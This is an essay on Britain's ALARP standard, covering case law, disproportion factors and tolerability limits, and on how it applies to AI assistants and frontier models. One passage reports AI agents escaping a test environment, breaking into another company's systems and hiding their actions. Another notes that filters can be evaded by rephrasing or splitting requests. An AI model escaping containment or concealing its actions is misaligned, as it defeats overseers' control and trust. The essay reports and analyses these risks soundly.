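# What ALARP Reasoning Implies for Accepting Residual Risk from AI Assistants

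## Residual risk, AI assistants and the question of when to stop reducing risk

In Britain, people who create risks at work must reduce them until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. This standard is also relevant to AI assistants, which are general-purpose or specialised AI systems that answer questions, give advice or act for a person. They include "agents" that operate software tools on their own. Some organisations now give assistants work in which a mistake could injure someone. Many assistants run on models trained by a few frontier developers, the companies that make the most capable general-purpose models. Both the organisations and the developers can add safeguards, and both must eventually decide whether the remaining risk is small enough to accept or whether they owe the people exposed to it another safeguard.

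### Hazard, risk and what remains

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, gives the standard definitions of hazard and risk in *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide mainly for its new staff. A hazard is any object, substance or activity that can cause harm, such as water on a staircase. A risk is the likelihood that the hazard will cause harm, together with how bad that harm would be. The same water is a small risk on two steps down to a locked storeroom and a much larger one on a steep flight that elderly visitors climb all day.

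Suppose the staircase is in an office, just inside a street door where the rain blows in. The employer is the duty holder, the person or organisation legally responsible for controlling the risk. The employer lays a mat, fixes grip strips to the treads, puts up a handrail and asks the caretaker to mop on wet mornings. The mat, grip strips and mopping make a fall less likely, and the handrail makes it less serious. Someone may still slip on a morning when the rain is heavy and the caretaker is late. The risk that remains after the chosen safeguards are in place is called the residual risk.

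The employer could go further by adding a canopy over the door or hiring an attendant to dry the stairs all day. At some point the next measure becomes absurd, even though it would still prevent the occasional fall. HSE acknowledges in its guide that only stopping an activity removes its risk entirely, and that people will sometimes come to harm even where the duty holder has done everything the law requires.

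A safety case, such as one written for a nuclear plant or an aircraft, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea through the safety-critical industries that have relied on it for decades. Staircases don't normally need a safety case, but one for an office staircase would start from the claim that staff can use it in wet weather at an acceptable risk. Narrower claims would support that one: water does not stay on the treads for long, the treads grip even when wet, and a person who slips can reach the rail. Each narrower claim would need evidence, such as the caretaker's log, a slip test or an inspection of the rail's fixings, and an explanation of why that evidence is enough.

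A safety case covers only a "given use in a given setting". If a nursery took over the building, the same stairs with the same mat would need a new argument, because small children fall differently and cannot reach the rail. Feakins and colleagues also stress that a safety case applies throughout a system's life, from the start of development to retirement. In some industries the duty holder must submit the case to an authority for examination. The frontier developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written safety cases into their frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that commit a developer to particular safeguards once its models reach particular capabilities.

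### How AI assistants add risk

Risks from AI assistants are harder to locate than a visible hazard such as a puddle. They fall into three kinds, which differ in who gets hurt, how often, and how well anyone can measure the danger beforehand.

One residual risk is that an assistant's errors will enter someone else's safety-critical work. *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) draws on examples from HSE's own staff and an anonymous survey of industry. It reports that firms use large language models to support risk assessments and draft safety documents. One respondent's company generated such documents with OpenAI's GPT-4, but managers reviewed every document before use, and the company kept the tool out of high-risk operations. Respondents worried that inaccuracies would enter safety assessments, that staff would rely too much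 on the tools, and that workers would lose skills. The survey circulated mainly on LinkedIn, so it is better evidence of what some firms do than of how common these practices are.

An assistant in this position never touches the machinery, but its draft of the procedure for cutting the power before maintenance might leave out a step. A supervisor approves the draft, and a technician follows it. For anyone to be hurt, the assistant has to make the error and the supervisor has to miss it, so a human check is the obvious safeguard. Over-reliance is a particular worry because it weakens that check. A supervisor who has read fifty faultless drafts is likely to read the next one faster. The residual risk is the errors that the assistant makes and the supervisor misses.

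Some errors in AI-written safety documents do seem to reach workers. In September 2026 TRADESAFE, an American supplier of workplace safety equipment, surveyed workers in manufacturing, construction, warehousing and similar trades. More than a third had come across at least one AI-written safety document that was out of date, was unclear or left out a step needed to deal with a hazard, according to Human Resources Director's *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (2026). Company leaders were much more likely than safety professionals to believe that someone independent reviewed the AI drafts. TRADESAFE sells safety products, and workers' recollections cannot show whether AI drafts contain more mistakes than the ones people write. The disagreement between leaders and safety professionals is more telling, since a review reduces no risk if managers only believe it happens.

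A different risk comes from small harms spread over very many users. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), gives the example of a diagnostic tool that works less well for patients from minority ethnic groups. This fault can arise when developers train a system on data that includes few people from some groups. Each patient in the affected group has a slightly higher chance of a missed diagnosis, so no single consultation need look dangerous. But a widely used tool repeats the fault in every clinic that has installed it, so it affects more patients than a doctor with the same weakness would in one practice.

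The number of people an assistant can be expected to harm is the chance of harm in each use multiplied by the number of uses. When the number of uses is enormous, a chance too small for any individual to worry about can still injure people regularly. These injuries are also easy to overlook. A crane collapse prompts an investigation, but people would notice a slight rise in the rate of missed diagnoses only by comparing records from many clinics.

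Misuse and loss of control can also cause rare, very large harms. Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. Rough mentions cyberattacks, which AI makes quicker and easier to stage at scale, and help with engineering a virus as a weapon. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside the limits its operators set and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. A partial example occurred in the summer of 2026, when AI agents escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation at OpenAI, reached the internet, broke into the systems of the machine learning company Hugging Face and took steps to hide what they had done.

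That incident showed that agents can get out of an environment built to contain them, but it was not a catastrophe and cannot establish how likely one is. According to Rough, researchers disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. They disagree in part about whether an AI with greater intellectual capacity than humans is possible, and whether anyone could control it. The employer with the wet stairs can look up how many people fell last winter, but no such record exists for a harm that has never happened. Its severity may be vast while its likelihood is disputed, so one of the two quantities that define risk has no reliable value.

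### Why none of these risks goes to zero

An organisation can eliminate an assistant's errors by not using the assistant, but people must then do the work, and they also leave steps out of procedures when they are tired. Giving up the assistant therefore exchanges one residual risk for another, which may be smaller or larger. If the organisation keeps the assistant and adds a reviewer, the reviewer will catch many errors and miss some, and a second reviewer will catch some of those the first missed.

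If an assistant is used enough, any error rate above zero will produce some harm, even if the harm to each user is small. If a developer tried to avoid this by making its assistant refuse every question that touches on medicine, chemicals or electricity, some people would hurt themselves when a correct answer would have prevented it.

Developers try to prevent misuse with filters and other guardrails that block harmful content, but Rough describes these as "not infallible". A determined person can rephrase a request or split it into pieces that each look innocent. Testing before release helps, but testers can only try a sample of what users will later attempt. Loss of control is even harder to rule out, because a test environment is a safeguard that can fail, as OpenAI's did. A developer can eliminate the risk from a new model by never training it, which is equivalent to closing the staircase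 and may sometimes be the right decision. Otherwise, some risk remains, and someone has to decide when to stop reducing it.

ALARP is one answer to the question of when to stop reducing risk. The duty holder must adopt each further safeguard unless the money, time and trouble it requires would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. To leave a safeguard out, the duty holder must show that the disproportion is gross, not merely that the burden exceeds the benefit.

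### Where British law stands

Organisations in Britain that use AI at work already have to meet the ALARP test. The main statute, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, sets goals and, as HSE explains, lets duty holders choose how to achieve them. Because the Act is not tied to particular machinery, HSE's current statement on AI treats the legislation as applying whatever technology an employer uses. Where a use of AI affects health and safety in the workplace, the organisation must carry out a risk assessment and put controls in place to reduce the risk, including from cyber security threats, "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP). HSE regards this statutory wording as equivalent to ALARP.

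The Act also applies to some companies that make AI systems. Section 6 places duties on anyone who designs, manufactures, imports or supplies an article for use at work. Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions* reproduces a parliamentary answer in which the government took the view that these duties apply to AI and machine learning software. The supplier must work out what testing is necessary to ensure that the product is safe, and carry it out. A company that sells an assistant to factories may therefore owe a duty alongside the factory's. But section 6 is about articles for use at work, not whether a developer should train a more capable model in the first place or what members of the public might do with one.

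No British statute applies an ALARP test specifically to frontier models. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee told the House of Commons that the UK had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026). Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding regulation for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but Rough found in October 2026 that the government had still not introduced it. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers powers to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but as of October they had not used them.

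A statute is also unlikely soon. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law to slow or regulate frontier AI. Reynolds also opposed a legal duty to have models independently tested before release, and argued that a country acting alone might lose access to the most advanced ones. The government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but only when companies volunteer to cooperate. For now, if a frontier developer described its residual risk as ALARP, no regulator could hold it to that standard for the model as a whole. The developer would also have to decide for itself what counts as an acceptable harm, as the committee listed the lack of such a definition first among the gaps.

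### Two decisions

ALARP reasoning applies to two decisions about AI, which different people make with very different knowledge. In one, an organisation decides whether to let an AI assistant do safety-related work, and with what safeguards. The organisation knows the task and the people who would be hurt if it went wrong. It often also knows how well its staff did the work without the assistant, so it can compare the two. If the results are bad, it can switch the assistant off.

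A frontier developer decides whether to train a more capable model and whether to release it. It cannot list all the ways people will use the model, and misuse or loss of control could harm many people who were never its customers. Waiting until release to consider the risk may be too late, since the OpenAI agents broke out during an internal evaluation. If the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, it cannot reliably recall the copies.

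Both the organisation that uses an AI tool and the company that makes it can miss small harms spread over many users. A hospital that uses a diagnostic tool sees only its own patients, perhaps too few to show a pattern, and could reasonably conclude that its residual risk is low. The company is better placed to add up the results from every hospital, if it collects them.

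## What "reasonably practicable" and "gross disproportion" mean

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act does not define "reasonably practicable", so the courts have had to define it. The definition HSE relies on comes from a court case about a death in a coal mine.

### A rock fall at Marine Colliery

Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, was walking along an underground road when a large part of its side fell and killed him. The cause was a "glassy slant", a patch of smooth, slippery material that doesn't bind to the rock around it. This one was a fossilised tree hidden in the wall. The road was about 400 yards long, and timber supported roughly half of it, but not the wall that fell.

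The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every such road secure, unless that was not reasonably practicable. The National Coal Board argued that there had been no sign of the defect. Since nobody could tell which walls hid a slant, the only real precaution was to line every road in every mine, which the Board called an impossible burden. The trial judge agreed, but the Court of Appeal unanimously reversed the decision in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949).

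Lord Justice Asquith said that, before any accident happens, the owner must weigh the "quantum of risk" against the sacrifice, meaning the money, time or trouble that the precaution would take. The owner escapes liability only by showing a gross disproportion between the two, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice".

The Board lost because it had not shown what timbering would cost, either for this road or for all its mines, or how much risk the timber would remove. The judges did not agree on whether to weigh cost against risk for the one road or for all the mines. Lord Justice Singleton considered only the road where Edwards died and saw no reason why the Board could not have secured the whole of it, when half was already secure. Lord Justice Tucker also looked mainly at that spot, but would have listened to evidence that the Board had a plan to secure all its roads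 in order of priority. A company may be able to afford a safeguard in one mine even if installing it in every mine would be ruinous. Similarly, a firm may be unable to check everything an AI assistant writes but still able to check the few documents that tell technicians how to cut the power.

### Who has to prove what

Asquith placed the burden of proof on the mine owner, and the House of Lords confirmed in 1968 that employers also bear it under later factory legislation. An injured worker must show that the workplace was unsafe, and the employer must then prove that making it safe was not reasonably practicable. Elliott and Appleby, a barrister and a solicitor, explain in the trade magazine *SHP* that the same applies in criminal prosecutions under the 1974 Act. Once the prosecution has established that people were exposed to a risk, the employer must prove that it did all that was reasonably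 practicable. A firm that never estimated the cost of a second reviewer would therefore struggle to prove, after an accident, that one would have been too expensive.

In *Austin Rover Group Ltd v Her Majesty's Inspector of Factories* (1990), Lord Goff held in the House of Lords that a court must weigh how likely the risk was to materialise against the means of eliminating it, including their cost. Foreseeability is thus a matter of degree. An unlikely accident still counts, but less than a likely one, so the employer does not have to guard against everything imaginable.

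A court also may not use hindsight. *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited and others* (2011) concerned knitting workers in Derbyshire and Nottinghamshire who had lost hearing after years beside noisy machines. Much of the noise was below 90 decibels, and responsible employers at the time did not think that level required action. In the UK Supreme Court, Lord Mance judged safety by the knowledge and standards of the day, rejecting the view that it is an unchanging absolute.

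Those standards change, however, and duty holders must keep up with them. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a note for inspectors of hazardous industries, describes a continuing duty to review risks and safeguards as knowledge and technology change. An organisation might have been unable to predict a particular kind of error when it bought an assistant. Once the supplier or another customer reports that error, the organisation can foresee it and has to reconsider its safeguards.

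### Good practice first, cost last

Most duty holders never need to calculate anything, because good practice for their hazard already reflects that judgment. Good practice means the safeguards that HSE recognises as satisfying the law when a duty holder applies them properly to a relevant case. According to HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003), it can come from official codes, HSE's guidance, technical standards or established industry practice. It is a minimum, and HSE distinguishes it from "best practice", which usually means a standard above what the law demands. Firms are not obliged to buy an expensive control just because a few unusually careful ones have adopted it.

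For situations that good practice does not fully cover, HSE sets out a series of steps. The duty holder first reviews how an accident could happen and what controls are already in place, then identifies the relevant good practice and complies with it. Next, it asks whether any other measures would reduce the risk further. Finally, it considers whether each extra measure is reasonably practicable, and it must implement those that are. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn document for inspectors of major chemical sites, put the last part as two questions: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?"

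Considering good practice first prevents a duty holder from using a calculation to justify omitting basic precautions. Under HSE's principles, a cost-benefit analysis cannot be the only argument for an ALARP decision or be used to undermine existing standards. A duty holder may control a risk in an unconventional way, but it must satisfy HSE that the risk is no greater than it would be under good practice.

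When a new technology has no good practice of its own, HSE expects the duty holder to follow whatever existing good practice applies and to work out the rest from first principles. A firm whose assistant drafts maintenance procedures might find no accepted standard for the assistant, but the drafts must still comply with well-established ways of isolating a machine from its power supply.

The answer is often obvious even from first principles. In HSE's extreme examples, spending £1 million to prevent five bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not. Numbers become useful for cases between these extremes.

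### The rule as a formula

A duty holder may leave out a safeguard only if

C > D × Δp × H

Here C is the sacrifice, expressed in pounds. Δp is the amount by which the safeguard reduces the probability of the harm, and H is the value of that harm, also in pounds. Multiplying Δp by H gives the expected harm that the safeguard would avert, which is its benefit. D is the disproportion factor, the number of times the sacrifice must exceed that benefit before the disproportion counts as gross. (Some safeguards, such as a hard hat, make an accident less harmful without making it less likely. Their benefit is the probability of the accident multiplied by the reduction in harm.)

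HSE's inspectors of hazardous industries do the same calculation in a different order. They divide the cost of a measure by the number of deaths it would prevent, then divide the result by a standard value for preventing one death. That value was about £1.65 million in 2008, according to HSE's withdrawn guidance. British officials derive such values partly from studies of what people are willing to pay for safety, and the values aren't the price of any particular person's life.

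Suppose a chemical works stores solvent in a large tank. Each year there is a 1 in 2,000 chance that someone will overfill it and the vapour will ignite, killing ten people. An independent device that shuts off the flow would cut the chance to 1 in 10,000. The reduction is 0.0004 a year, or 0.01 over the tank's remaining 25 years. At £1.65 million per death, H is £16.5 million, so the device would avert £165,000 of expected harm. It costs £400,000, paid at the start.

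The device costs 2.4 times the value of the harm it would avert, so it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP, whether the firm must fit it depends on the disproportion factor. If the factor is 3, the firm must fit any device that costs up to £495,000, including this one. If the factor is 2, the limit falls to £330,000 and the firm may leave the device out.

Two refinements can change the answer. One is discounting, which gives less weight to costs and benefits that arrive later. HSE cites a Treasury rate of 3.5% a year, but an effective rate of only about 1.5% for health and safety benefits, because people value safety more as their living standards rise. At 1.5%, the £165,000 falls to about £137,000. Multiplying by a factor of 3 gives about £410,000, so the firm must still fit the device, though only just.

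The other refinement, testing the assumptions, matters far more. HSE warns that estimates of accident frequency can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If explosions are ten times rarer than the firm thinks, the device averts only £16,500 of harm and costs 24 times its benefit. If they are ten times more common, it averts £1.65 million of harm, and even an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favour it. HSE therefore expects a duty holder to vary its assumptions and check whether the conclusion holds, particularly when using the figures to justify doing nothing more. Where the uncertainty is large, HSE expects the duty holder to adopt measures that look reasonable on their face.

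### How large is "gross"?

HSE has no formula for the disproportion factor, and it acknowledges in its principles for cost-benefit analysis that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what makes a disproportion gross. Its oldest rules of thumb come from its submission to the 1987 public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Suffolk. HSE suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For members of the public, it suggested 2 where the risk was low and 10 where it was high.

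Inspectors of other hazardous industries use a similar scale. For risks close to broadly acceptable, HSE sets the disproportion factor at 1 or more, and possibly 2 or more. The factor rises to at least 10 at the tolerability limit, above which cost cannot justify leaving a risk unreduced. Between those points, inspectors use professional judgement. They may also give more weight to the possible consequences if a hospital or school is nearby, or if one accident could kill many people.

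The idea that the factor should rise with the risk goes back to *Edwards*, where Tucker remarked that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have. HSE's withdrawn guidance gives a more systematic reason. The factor must be at least 1, because a lower one would be biased against safety. Beyond the tolerability limit, the duty holder must reduce the risk almost regardless of cost, as if the factor were infinite. If the factor stayed at 2 right up to the limit, a tiny increase in risk would make a modest duty almost unlimited. A rising factor makes that change less abrupt.

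This argument supports a rising factor, but it gives no reason to choose 10 over 5 or 20. The withdrawn guidance described 10 only as a value that had "been suggested". For the solvent tank, the most the firm must be ready to spend ranges from £165,000 to £1.65 million, depending on the factor chosen.

### What counts as a sacrifice

The hours a supervisor spends making sure people wear their ear defenders count as part of the sacrifice. The duty holder must subtract whatever the safeguard saves it. If an explosion at the solvent tank would also destroy £10 million of the firm's own equipment, the shut-off device saves an expected £100,000, and the net sacrifice falls from £400,000 to £300,000. With the undiscounted figures, the firm would then have to fit the device even with a factor of 2. HSE also expects realistic costs, so a firm may not reject a safeguard by pricing a needlessly elaborate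 version of it.

Some safeguards move a risk from one group of people to another. A site that replaces a bulk tank with drums may protect its neighbours while exposing the workers who change the drums. HSE subtracts the added risk to the workers from the safeguard's benefit, to the extent that the duty holder controls that risk. The UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025), guidance on ALARP for the nuclear industry, leaves wider effects on society out of the test, which covers only the risk and sacrifice associated with the duty holder's own business. A regulator may consider some broader factors when deciding how to respond to a breach, but those factors do not help to show that the duty holder complied.

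A firm's inability to pay doesn't lower the standard either. In *R v Howe and Son (Engineers) Ltd*, a leading case on sentencing, the Court of Appeal held that a company's size and financial strength cannot affect the care it owes. Otherwise, employees of small firms would face greater danger than employees of large ones. A start-up that uses an AI assistant to write safety procedures therefore owes its workers the same standard of care as a multinational doing the same work.

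Elliott and Appleby accept that the reasoning in *Howe* would cover public bodies too, but argue that it can't apply to them, because safety law should not make a hospital spend money that Parliament has not given it. This is a real difficulty, since a hospital can't simply raise its prices. But a lower standard would expose its staff to more danger because their employer was poor, which is what the court in *Howe* wanted to prevent.

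### Do the courts really require "gross" disproportion?

HSE says the disproportion must always be gross and cites *Edwards* as its authority, but the case gives that position weaker support than it appears to. Only one of the three judges, Asquith, framed the test as gross disproportion, while the other two used looser language. All three drew on an earlier case, *Coltness Iron Co v Sharp* (1938), in which Lord Atkin had asked only whether the time, trouble and expense were disproportionate to the risk. The Board had offered no evidence of cost, so the court never had to decide how large a disproportion would be enough.

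The House of Lords considered the same words in *Marshall v Gotham Co. Ld* (1954). The facts were very like those of *Edwards*, but this time the mine owner won. "Slickenside", a rare geological fault that no one knew how to detect in advance, had caused a roof fall that killed a miner. Lord Reid held that an employer must take a practicable precaution unless that would be unreasonable in the whole circumstances. The danger was very rare, and propping every roof would have taken considerable trouble and expense. The props would not have given anything like complete protection, and they might have given the miners a false sense of security. Lord Keith doubted that comparing risk with sacrifice could settle such cases. According to Elliott and Appleby, none of the judges used the phrase "gross disproportion".

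The sharpest criticism came in *Baker*. The Court of Appeal had held that an employer must show "at least a substantial disproportion" before cost could outweigh a precaution. Lord Mance called this "an unjustified gloss" on a statute that required only what was reasonably practicable. Critics of HSE often quote the remark, but it carries less weight than a ruling because Lord Mance accepted that, once he had decided how to judge safety, the Court of Appeal's approach to reasonable practicability did not strictly arise. The case also concerned the Factories Act 1961, not the 1974 Act, and the two dissenting judges did refer to gross disproportion. Later in 2011 the Court of Appeal heard appeals against convictions under the 1974 Act but did not settle the matter. It said only that the answer depends on all the circumstances, mainly the foreseeable risk, the gravity of the injury and the implications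 of the ways of avoiding it.

Elliott and Appleby go further and argue that "gross" has no basis "in law or logic". A breach of the 1974 Act is a crime, and they reason that a crime should require a worse lapse than a claim for compensation. They suggest that if a civil court would expect an employer to spend £1.5 million to prevent a death, a criminal court might expect only about £0.5 million. They assume that the prosecution has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the safeguard was worth its cost. But the Act makes the employer prove that a safeguard was not reasonably practicable, as they explain elsewhere in the article. Their reading of the case law is more persuasive than this argument about criminal guilt.

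In November 2025, the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) recommended that ministers make regulations under the 1974 Act to replace gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate to the level of risk, as quoted in the law firm Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*. The government accepted all 47 recommendations in principle, and Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation* reports that the government expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027. Separately, HSE (2025) has been reviewing its own ALARP guidelines for inspectors, which date from 2001.

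Changing the test from "gross" to "proportionate" would matter for safeguards like the shut-off device, which cost a few times their estimated benefit. It would make no difference to a safeguard that costs less than the harm it averts, which duty holders would have to provide under either test, or to one that costs a hundred times its benefit, which neither test would require.

### Removing a safeguard to save money

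The formula describes a decision about adding a safeguard. Some duty holders also use it to argue that they may remove an existing safeguard because it costs far more than the harm it prevents. Safety specialists call this argument "reverse ALARP".

HSE largely rejects the argument for relaxing existing controls to save money. The computation starts from the current situation, with those controls in place, and HSE describes any relaxation of them as "exceptional". It might allow one if new evidence showed that a substance was far less toxic than everyone had thought, or if many fewer people were now at risk. It will not accept "a less protected but significantly cheaper option" merely because of the saving. However, HSE says that an employer that voluntarily adopted a standard higher than the law requires may return to one that is accepted as ALARP.

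Oddly, one of two identical factories may therefore have to keep a safeguard that the other would never have had to install. This is partly because the factories no longer face the same sacrifice. The one with the safeguard has already paid for it and would save only the running costs by removing it. This explains the difference well for a concrete wall, which costs little to keep, but less well for a human check, where nearly all the cost is an annual salary. Human checks are also the safeguards that a firm is most likely to want to replace with an AI assistant.

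At a hypothetical firm, a second engineer checks every draft procedure for cutting the power before maintenance. The engineer's time costs £60,000 a year, and an AI assistant could do the checking for £5,000. In a typical year the drafts contain 100 errors, of which the engineer catches 90 and the assistant would catch 80. The firm estimates the expected harm from the ten additional missed errors at £4,000. Replacing the engineer with the assistant would save £55,000, nearly 14 times the expected harm, and that ratio is higher than any disproportion factor HSE has cited.

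That calculation will not justify the change. If the second reading is good practice in the industry, HSE does not normally accept less protection than it provides, and the assistant would provide less. The firm also can't replace the engineer and offer to spend the savings on better machine guards if those guards are reasonably practicable, because it already owes them to its workers.

The firm would have a better case if it could show that the assistant left the risk no higher than the engineer did. To show this, it would have to compare the harm that the errors each one missed could do, on the same set of drafts. Equal catch rates would not be enough, because an assistant that caught 95 errors, mostly misspelt part numbers, but missed the one that left a cable live would be a worse safeguard than an engineer who caught 90, including that one.

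The firm should also consider keeping the engineer and adding the assistant, because HSE expects duty holders to implement every reasonably practicable option or combination of options. Suppose the assistant caught half of the ten errors that the engineer misses. By the firm's estimate, that would avert £2,000 of harm a year for £5,000, so the cost would be 2.5 times the benefit. With a disproportion factor of 3, the firm would have to buy the assistant as well as keep the engineer. However, the benefit could disappear if the engineer read less carefully because the assistant had already checked the draft.

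### ALARP beside other rules

People sometimes confuse ALARP with several other rules for accepting a risk. The solvent tank example shows how their results differ.

| Rule | What the duty holder must do | Must the firm fit the £400,000 shut-off device? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cost-benefit analysis | Adopt a safeguard if its benefit exceeds its cost | No, because it averts only £165,000 of harm |
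| ALARP | Adopt a safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit | Yes with a factor of 3, no with a factor of 2 |
| As far as possible, read literally | Adopt every safeguard that would reduce the risk | Yes, and it would have to at £40 million too |
| At least as safe as the present system | Make sure that the risk does not rise | No, because without the device the tank is as safe as it was yesterday |

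Cost-benefit analysis weighs a pound of cost and a pound of averted harm equally. Under ALARP, the duty holder must start by presuming it will adopt the safeguard, and the disproportion factor expresses how hard that presumption is to overturn. The cost-benefit comparison is only one consideration. For example, HSE may also consider how the public feels about a risk when the hazard is serious.

In *Edwards*, Asquith distinguished "reasonably practicable" from "physically possible", and in *Marshall* the House of Lords refused to treat "reasonably practicable" as meaning merely "practicable". The phrase "as far as possible", which EU medical device law also uses, would leave no room for cost if taken literally.

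AI suppliers are most likely to compare an assistant with the present system, because they can then say that it makes fewer mistakes than the people it would replace. This comparison is relevant, because a new arrangement that is worse than good practice will normally fail the ALARP test. But it can't show that a risk is ALARP, because that depends on what else the duty holder could do now. If an assistant makes half as many errors as the old process, the risk still isn't ALARP if nobody has added a £500 check that would catch most of the remaining errors.

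## Risks too high to accept, and harms too large to weigh

A duty holder can apply the formula for gross disproportion correctly and still run a very dangerous operation. If every remaining safeguard would be ruinously expensive, the duty holder can reject them all on cost-benefit grounds, however many people are likely to die. HSE prevents this by setting a tolerability limit, above which cost cannot justify leaving a risk in place. It also sets a much lower level of risk, below which it rarely asks for further safeguards.

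### HSE's three regions

The limits come from nuclear power. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had conducted the public inquiry into Sizewell B, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on the tolerable risk from nuclear power stations so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond to them. HSE did so in 1988, and its *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the approach to other hazards. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues point out in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that HSE wrote the 2001 document to explain its own decisions, but that industry uses it widely too. HSE has since archived the document and is republishing the framework on its website, and it does not intend to change the principles.

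The framework divides risks into three regions. In the unacceptable region, HSE rules an activity out whatever its benefits, unless the duty holder can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to continue. For example, a rescue crew may briefly run such a risk to save a life. In the broadly acceptable region, risks are about as small as those people disregard in daily life. HSE doesn't usually ask for further action there, although the duty to do whatever is reasonably practicable still applies. The tolerable region lies between these two, and the duty holder must keep risks there ALARP and review them periodically. A risk is "tolerable" if society will live with it to secure some benefit, provided someone is controlling it properly, even if some people wouldn't agree to take it.

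HSE sets numerical boundaries only for risks of death. For workers, the upper limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year. For members of the public, who have the risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society", it is 1 in 10,000. The boundary of the broadly acceptable region is 1 in a million a year for both groups. By comparison, a person's risk of dying from any cause averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime.

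HSE calls these figures guidelines and says that the upper limits "rarely bite", because it derived them from the activities that are hardest to control. In 1999/2000, about 1 in 21,000 construction workers died at work. A building firm whose workers faced a 1 in 1,100 annual risk of death would be within the limit but nearly twenty times as dangerous as the industry average. It would struggle to show that it had done everything reasonably practicable.

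The framework combines three ways of judging risk, each of which HSE considers inadequate alone. The upper limit reflects the idea that everyone has a right to a certain level of protection, but a regulator that relied only on limits would tend to regulate for unrealistic worst cases. Weighing costs against benefits avoids that problem but sets no limit on the risk to any one person. Requiring the best available technology ignores cost, so it would require furniture makers to keep their workshops as clean as a medicines factory.

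### A small risk to each of a billion people

HSE's individual limits give odd results for a product with a very large number of users. Suppose a billion people use an AI assistant, and each has a one-in-a-million chance every year of dying because of its advice. Each user's risk is at the boundary of the broadly acceptable region, yet 1,000 people a year die. At the upper limit for the public, 100,000 would die each year without the limit being exceeded for anyone, because an individual limit restricts each person's risk regardless of how many people are exposed.

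The cost side of the ALARP test does take account of the total number of deaths. At HSE's 2008 value of £1.65 million per death, a filter that prevented a tenth of the 1,000 deaths would be worth £165 million a year. With a disproportion factor of 2, the developer would have to spend up to £330 million a year on it. But a developer that looked only at individual risk might never do this calculation. In its withdrawn guidance for chemical sites, HSE assumed that further measures were not reasonably practicable in the broadly acceptable region, provided the duty holder followed good practice and had considered any obvious, cheap improvements. That assumption saves pointless paperwork for a factory with 200 workers, but it could excuse the developer of a product with a billion users from preventing hundreds of deaths.

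An average can also hide people who are at much greater risk. If all 1,000 deaths occurred among a million users with a particular heart condition, those users would each face a risk of 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit for the public. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) gives a similar example, in which self-driving cars halve total road deaths but double pedestrian deaths. HSE addresses this problem by assessing the risk to "hypothetical persons" who represent the most exposed groups. For a nuclear plant, these might include a child who never leaves the nearest house and someone who eats large amounts of the local food most likely to be contaminated. For an AI assistant, the equivalent might be a person with several prescriptions and no regular doctor, who asks it about doses every day.

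HSE sometimes acts on a risk even when the average risk is low. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Great Britain each year through fires, explosions and carbon monoxide poisoning, a risk within the broadly acceptable region. But some of these deaths happened because landlords had avoided paying for simple safety checks, often in homes let to young people. HSE responded with enforcement and publicity, and said that such concerns in effect override the averages.

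### Accidents that kill many people at once

"Societal risk" is HSE's term for the relationship between how often an accident happens and how many people it affects. Besides giving accidents with many deaths extra weight when it judges gross disproportion, HSE sets a limit for them. At a single major industrial site, it regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. (The figure of 50 deaths also appears in American laws and bills on frontier AI.)

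A danger can exceed this limit even when it is within the individual limits. Suppose 50,000 people live around a chemical works, and an explosion that would kill 50 of them is expected once in 1,000 years. Each neighbour's average risk of death from it is one in a million a year, which is at the broadly acceptable boundary. But the explosion is five times as likely as HSE's limit for an accident of that size allows.

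The figure comes from a political decision about the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Ministers judged the risk to the surrounding population to be just tolerable after improvements, and HSE based its criterion on that judgment. HSE warns that the criterion may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. The withdrawn guidance also noted that HSE's policy was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risk, although it wanted duty holders to adopt cheaper measures voluntarily.

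For accidents of other sizes, the withdrawn guidance assumed that the permitted frequency falls in proportion as the number of deaths rises. An accident that kills 500 people may happen no more than once in 50,000 years, and one that kills 5,000 no more than once in 500,000 years. HSE did not intend this rule for global catastrophes, but extending it to the deaths of all eight billion people alive gives a limit of about once in 800 billion years, and no developer could show that its model met that limit.

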